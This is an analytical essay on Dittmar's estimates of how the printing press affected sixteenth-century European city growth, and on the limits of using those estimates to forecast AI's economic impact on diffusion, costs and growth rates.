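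Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2021), in *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, studied the shift from Latin, which only 1–2% of people could read, to the languages people spoke. Between 1500 and 1600, the share of titles in spoken languages rose from about 30% to almost 60%. They found that, among 232 cities with printers, those with twice as many titles in spoken languages between 1518 and 1600 grew about 0.05 log points more in the following century.

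To separate cause from effect, Binzel and colleagues used the similarity of each city's language to Latin as an instrumental variable. They reason that a language close to Latin could borrow Latin words and grammar, which made it easier to standardize for print. Using this instrument raised the estimate to about 0.09 log points for each doubling of titles. They put the gain from moving from Bamberg's 100 titles to Valencia's 905 at 17%, but their coefficient implies about 33%.

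Binzel and colleagues measured similarity to Latin by how often different types of consonant appeared in the titles of books printed in each city. Counts based on few titles are erratic and tend to make a language look less like Latin than it was, so a city's language could seem less like Latin simply because the city printed little. The result holds when they drop the quarter of cities with the fewest titles, so this problem probably does not explain all of it. They also tried to test whether Latin printing had a similar effect, but similarity to Latin did not predict how much Latin a city printed, so that test is uninformative.

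These studies suggest that content, readership and competition mattered more for growth than the press itself. A city could not print its own manuals without a press, but a press that produced mostly sermons probably did little for growth. If so, Dittmar's estimate of 0.19 averages cities that gained a lot with cities that gained almost nothing, which fits his finding that the advantage was concentrated in ports.

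### Why national figures might show nothing

Dittmar quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who argued in 2001 that printing's effect on the economy as a whole was "unmeasurably small". Economists estimate an industry's direct contribution to overall productivity growth by multiplying the industry's productivity growth by its share of the economy. The two-thirds fall in book prices suggests that productivity in making books roughly tripled, a gain of about 1.1 log points. If books accounted for 0.1% of all spending, printing would have raised overall productivity by about 0.11% in fifty years, too little to detect in data from the period. Demand for books also responded only modestly to lower prices, so printing remained a small industry.

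Dittmar replies that this calculation leaves out spillovers, which are benefits to people other than the buyer and seller. If a merchant learned bookkeeping from a cheap manual and taught it to his partners and apprentices, the gains would show up in trade, not in printing. This is a good reason not to judge printing's economic effect by the size of the industry. But large spillovers should have raised productivity somewhere, and Clark found no sign of that in the aggregate figures.

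Joerg Baten and Jan Luiten van Zanden offered contrary evidence in 2008, finding that differences in book production between European countries were significantly associated with wages. But Dittmar notes that the wages came from a simulation, not historical records. Queiró adds that a count of all books may reflect literacy or spending on luxuries as much as useful knowledge. Countries may have bought more books because they were richer, so the association is weak evidence against Clark.

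### The total for all cities

Dittmar estimates the overall effect by multiplying the growth advantage of printing cities by their share of the 495 cities in his main regression:

0.19 × (135 ÷ 495) ≈ 0.05 log points

The average city grew by 0.27 log points in the 1500s. If printing contributed 0.05 log points, it would account for about 19% of that growth, close to Dittmar's figure of 18%. Spread over a century, that contribution is only about 0.05% a year.

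Dittmar also gives a figure of 68%, based on the much less certain estimate of 0.58. The same formula gives 59% for that estimate, and the figures perhaps differ because the estimate comes from a different sample, of 410 cities. He concludes that printing accounted for "at least 18%" of city growth, but 18% is a central estimate, not a minimum. The rough 95% range around 0.19 is 0.07 to 0.31, which implies a share of 7% to 31%.

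The formula weights every city equally, although printing cities had 58% of the urban population in 1500. If a press added 0.19 log points to growth in cities of every size, printing raised the total urban population by about 0.11 log points, or 0.11% a year. That would be nearly 60% of city growth, which averaged about 0.19 log points when weighted by population. But Dittmar's regression does not show that the largest cities gained proportionally as much as the others.

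Both calculations count only cities, but most Europeans lived in the countryside. If a tenth of the population lived in cities, an extra 0.05 log points of city growth would equal about 0.5% of Europe's population over a century. An effect of that size could be real but too small to detect in national productivity figures, so Clark and Dittmar could both be right.

### Growth created or moved

The calculation also assumes that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them. Dittmar states this in a footnote and refers to supporting evidence in an online appendix. The assumption matters because his explanation depends on migration, without which early modern cities would have shrunk. Migrants from villages would have increased the total urban population, but if migrants came from other towns, those towns lost people, and part of the gap between cities with and without presses reflects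 those losses.

The table shows how much net growth a gap of 0.19 log points would represent, depending on where the extra residents came from. For simplicity, it treats all cities as equally large.

| Extra residents who came from cities without presses | Gain in printing cities | Loss in other cities | Net growth across all cities | Share of average city growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 19% |
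| Half | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 8% |
| All | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0% |

A regression comparing the two groups of cities would give the same 0.19 in all three cases. Country averages do not settle the question either. In Spain, printing cities grew by 0.37 log points in the 1500s while other cities shrank by 0.15, as might happen if people had moved from the other cities to the printing cities. In the Netherlands, cities without presses grew by 0.53, faster than the printing cities. The studies by Queiró and by Binzel and colleagues have the same limitation, because they also compare cities with one another.

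Even when people moved to a city from the countryside, the economy gained only the difference between what they produced in the city and what they had produced at home. They also faced higher death rates there.

The calculation could also be too low. If books travelled as widely as Zhao argues, printing also raised growth in cities without presses, and the formula leaves out those gains. Dittmar's comparison would not show a benefit that reached every city equally.

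## What the study can and cannot say about AI

Writers on AI often mention Gutenberg but rarely cite Dittmar. No published forecast appears to use his estimates of 0.19 or 0.58 log points as a base rate for AI. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) cites his paper, but it is about the origins of modern growth, not the effects of AI.

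Most of the other references to printing are brief. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists printing among 16 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, by the economist Diane Coyle (2026), compares today's forecasters to a scribe seeing a press for the first time. Neither cites Dittmar. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* gives figures for the output of books in Western Europe and their price in England, but these do not measure printing's effect on growth.

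Economists who expect the economic gains from AI to come late usually cite steam, electricity or computers rather than printing. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Fortune (2026) reported on a research brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that compares AI with the early internet. By contrast, a column in Addis Fortune (2026) uses Gutenberg's press as its example of an invention that did not immediately raise living standards.

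Dittmar's results show how a technology could help particular cities while hardly changing the national figures. They therefore support the claim that a real effect can be missing from national statistics better than they support any claim about the timing or size of AI's economic benefits. The usual example of such an effect is computers before the mid-1990s, which Dittmar compared with printing. Any further conclusion about AI needs at least one of four additional steps.

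### Four steps from printing to AI

Dittmar estimated only the difference in growth between cities with printing and cities without it, so his result does not show that widespread use of AI will make whole economies grow faster. The lead of 0.19 log points could understate the total benefit of printing, because useful knowledge tends to spread. For example, if merchants elsewhere copied what the books taught, printing might have added 0.30 to growth in printing cities and 0.11 in the others. The average gain across all cities would then be about 0.16, three times the 0.05 that Dittmar's calculation implies. But the lead could also overstate the benefit, if it partly reflects people moving to printing cities from the others. Dittmar's data do not show which effect was larger. The same problem affects comparisons of firms today, since a firm that adopts AI early may grow by taking customers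 from its competitors.

A forecaster who wants to predict incomes also has to convert population into income per person. In the Malthusian account, better technology led to more people, not richer ones. Population in rich countries no longer responds to income in that way, so a similar improvement today should mostly raise incomes. This suggests a way to defend the conversion. In a simple model, output depends on productivity, the number of workers and something fixed, such as land. If people keep arriving until income per person is back where it started, then, in log points:

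productivity gain = fixed factor's share of output × population gain

If the fixed factor's share was a third, a population gain of 0.19 corresponds to a productivity gain of about 0.06, or 6% over a century. If the share was a tenth, the productivity gain was only about 2%. Nobody knows the right share for a sixteenth-century city, and the model ignores the higher urban death rate. But the model suggests that printing had a smaller effect on productivity than on population. Dittmar cites modern research in which cities with more educated people grew faster in both population and productivity. This supports using population as a sign of prosperity, but it doesn't show how much prosperity a given population gain represents.

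The length of the delay is even harder to determine, because the population data have only one figure per century. On average, printing cities got their presses in 1476. If most of the extra growth came by 1510, the delay was about a generation. If it came in the 1590s, the delay was more than a century. The figures for 1500 and 1600 would be the same in either case. The study therefore doesn't show that information technologies take a hundred years to increase economic growth, since a hundred years is just the interval between its population figures.

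Printing cities had no clear lead by 1500, which suggests a long delay before printing brought economic benefits, though the data are too noisy to rule out an early benefit. The output of merchants' manuals points to an earlier benefit. Dittmar shows that the number of manuals grew fastest at first and that growth had slowed to about 1% a year by the late 1500s. Steam and computers are better guides to delays, because economists have more frequent data on them. They also suggest that delays are getting shorter. Kishtainy describes the productivity gains from information technology as faster and larger than the early gains from steam.

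Finally, Dittmar's study cannot provide a base rate for how often promising technologies succeed. Its 205 printing cities are all observations of a single technology, which historians study closely because it turned out to matter. A proper base rate would require a list of inventions that looked as promising as AI at the same stage, including those that disappointed. Baily and colleagues' 16 technologies cannot serve as that list, since all of them succeeded. Such a list is hard to compile because, as DeSantis (2024) explains in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, researchers identify general-purpose technologies after the fact, since their wider effects take decades to appear.

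Printing still has some value as a starting point because forecasters have few comparable cases, and most of those lack any estimate of cause and effect. One case with a known margin of error is better than an impression of what Gutenberg achieved. From it, forecasters can learn that an information technology may be able to raise growth, but not how often that happens or what the typical effect is.

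### How quickly each technology spread

Half a century after Gutenberg's invention, 11% of Europe's historic cities had a press, and 40 of the 100 largest had none. AI has spread much faster. DeSantis cites a count of 57 million users in ChatGPT's first month. Four years after OpenAI released the chatbot, more than a billion people now use AI, about one in eight worldwide.

A share of cities is not directly comparable with a share of people. Cities with presses had 58% of the recorded urban population in 1500. If a tenth of Europeans lived in cities, about 6% of all Europeans lived in a city with a press, and many of those could not read. So by this measure too, AI has reached a larger share of people in four years than printing did in fifty.

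Figures on firms' use of AI are less informative. DeSantis cites a 2022 survey by the consultancy McKinsey that found half of public companies had adopted AI or soon would. But Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of the firms using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. A press was so expensive that whoever paid for one must have expected a good deal of business, whereas an employee can try a chatbot for free. Counts of users therefore exaggerate AI's progress compared with printing.

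The difference in prices is larger still. Book prices fell by two-thirds in fifty years, or about 2.2% a year. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a two-thirds fall takes about five months. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

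These figures somewhat overstate the difference. Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, but many users move to newer, more expensive models as soon as they appear. By contrast, a reader in 1500 bought much the same text as a reader in 1450 for less money. Still, no plausible adjustment would bring the two rates close together.

Book prices also began to fall more slowly. Dittmar reports that printing technology barely changed between 1500 and 1800. In the English data he cites, book prices levelled off at about a third of what they were before Gutenberg, and in the Dutch data they halved again over those three centuries. His later work with Seabold suggests a longer decline. On any of these estimates, most of the benefit of cheaper books came from a single invention, while AI developers keep improving their models.

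AI is spreading faster than printing did and is cheaper, which weakens the comparison because the printing cities' lead in growth depended on presses and books being scarce elsewhere. If every city had received a press in 1450, all of them might have grown faster, but Dittmar would have found no lead. Anyone with an internet connection can use much the same AI models on the day they are released. An economist who repeats Dittmar's study for AI could therefore find only a small gap between adopters and others, even if everyone benefits greatly.

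Any gaps that do open may depend on what people have besides the technology, much as the benefits of a press seem to have depended on having a port. For AI, the equivalent of a port might be good data, skilled staff or a business that is easy to reorganize. Far more companies use AI than make it, and only a few develop the leading models. Much of the gain will go to those few if they keep prices high, but more of it will go to their customers if they compete as printers did in cities with several firms.

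### Growth per century and growth per year

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years, while Epoch AI suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published three scenarios in 2026. According to Coyle, annual GDP growth is 2.4% in the "modest" scenario, 5.4% in the "substantial" one and 15.4% in the "extreme" one, which also has 12% unemployment.

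Dittmar's estimates of 0.19 to 0.58 log points over a century come to about 0.19% to 0.58% a year. GDP would grow by 0.19 log points in sixteen months at 15.4% a year, or in eight years at 2.4%.

Dittmar's figures measure extra growth in city population compared with similar cities, while Anthropic's measure total growth in an economy's output, including growth that would have happened without AI. If the economy would have grown 2% a year without AI, AI contributes only 0.4 percentage points in the modest scenario. This is within the range for printing, but the match is a coincidence and does not make the scenario more likely.

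A forecaster could try to avoid the difference in units by comparing proportions. On Dittmar's main estimate, printing cities grew by about 0.41 log points in the 1500s and other cities by 0.22, a difference of 0.19, so a press nearly doubled a city's growth. The table applies several such rules to an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year. All of them use the 0.19 estimate and assume that presses did not affect cities without them.

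| How the forecaster applies the estimate | Annual growth with AI |
|---|---|
| Add the average gain across all cities (0.05% a year) | 2.05% |
| Add the printing cities' lead (0.19% a year) | 2.2% |
| Raise growth in the same proportion as across all cities | 2.5% |
| Raise growth in the same proportion as in printing cities | 3.7% |

The history of printing gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. The lowest result would be almost impossible to notice, while the highest would be an extraordinary boom for a rich country. Starting from 0.58, a very imprecise estimate, would widen the range further.

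None of this rules out the substantial or extreme scenarios. They depend on how much work AI can do and how quickly firms hand it over, and the history of printing is not evidence about either. A contributor to a discussion published by AEI, an American think tank, argues that the simplifications in economists' growth models become less trustworthy the further the models are taken from the circumstances they were built to explain. This is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts of explosive growth, and equally to doubt forecasts that AI will have no more effect than earlier technologies. Broadband internet is a closer comparison than printing. Coyle notes that it added about one percentage point to annual US growth in the late 1990s.

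### Direct evidence on AI

Studies of AI at work are more relevant here than a study of sixteenth-century cities. Baily and colleagues summarize several in which AI helped people with particular tasks. Call-centre operators became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers completed a task almost 56% faster. Gains in single tasks can't simply be added together, because a programmer who writes code faster may then wait longer for someone to check it.

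Studies of whole jobs have found much less. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found virtually no effect on wages, hours or employment in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. Pethokoukis (2025) replies that economists should expect such a delay if AI is a general-purpose technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019) that such delays were the main reason impressive AI could coexist with weak productivity figures. The reply is reasonable, but an overrated technology would also have shown little effect after two years, so the Danish result cannot count in AI's favour. The result is also partly out of date, because the models have improved a great deal since.

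More recent evidence for the United States is still inconclusive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has so far raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. This gain comes from spending on AI rather than from using it. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Syverson (2026) concludes that economists cannot yet be certain whether AI is affecting productivity across the economy, or by how much.

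Printing does little to explain this pattern, even though it too may have had real effects that national figures missed. Books were a tiny industry, and nobody kept national accounts at the time. AI is a large and fast-growing part of investment, and governments publish productivity figures every quarter. An extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year could still be hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs in those figures, but an extra three percentage points, as in Anthropic's substantial scenario, would soon be noticeable.

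### Spreading ideas and producing them

Whether printing is a good comparison for AI depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al.) argues against treating large models mainly as intelligent agents. On that view, printing is a natural comparison, because a language model gives people a new way to use what others have written. An AI assistant that passes on the methods of the best call-centre workers would do roughly what a printed merchant's manual did.

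The book historian Sonja Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, objects to how AI's promoters use the comparison with printing. She regards the phrase in her title as a slogan that presents history as a series of liberating inventions and distracts from AI's environmental harm, surveillance and use of other people's labour. Dittmar's findings give her some support. The benefits he measured were uneven, and he thinks the religious wars that printing helped cause may have cancelled some of them.

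Others think AI differs from printing because it can help produce ideas as well as spread them. Baily and colleagues and Kishtainy both describe AI as an invention in the method of invention, a tool that makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues use the microscope as their example and contrast it with the light bulb, which stopped raising productivity once everyone had one. They point out that generative AI can produce computer code, chemical structures and mathematical proofs. If such a tool keeps making research more productive, it can raise growth for much longer than a technology that only spreads existing knowledge.

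Printing may also have helped people develop new ideas, so its contrast with AI is only partial. Dittmar cites economists who see new ideas as combinations of old ones, and historians who credit printing with making such combinations easier. But he thinks printing probably did little to spread industrial techniques, which moved with skilled workers. His estimates look more like the effect of a useful product, such as the light bulb, than of a research tool, such as the microscope, because most of the gain came in the first century. If AI speeds up research across many fields, those estimates are probably too low to use as a starting point for estimating its long-run effect.

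Coyle accepts that AI's potential for discovery is immense, but doubts that discoveries alone will drive growth. She thinks their economic value depends on whether they meet people's needs. She also expects that as AI makes some kinds of mental work cheap, spending will shift to other things, such as human relationships, and AI's share of the economy will shrink. Printing is now about 0.5% of British GDP and electricity generation about 2%. These small shares reflect what people now spend on the two technologies and don't measure how much poorer people would be without them.
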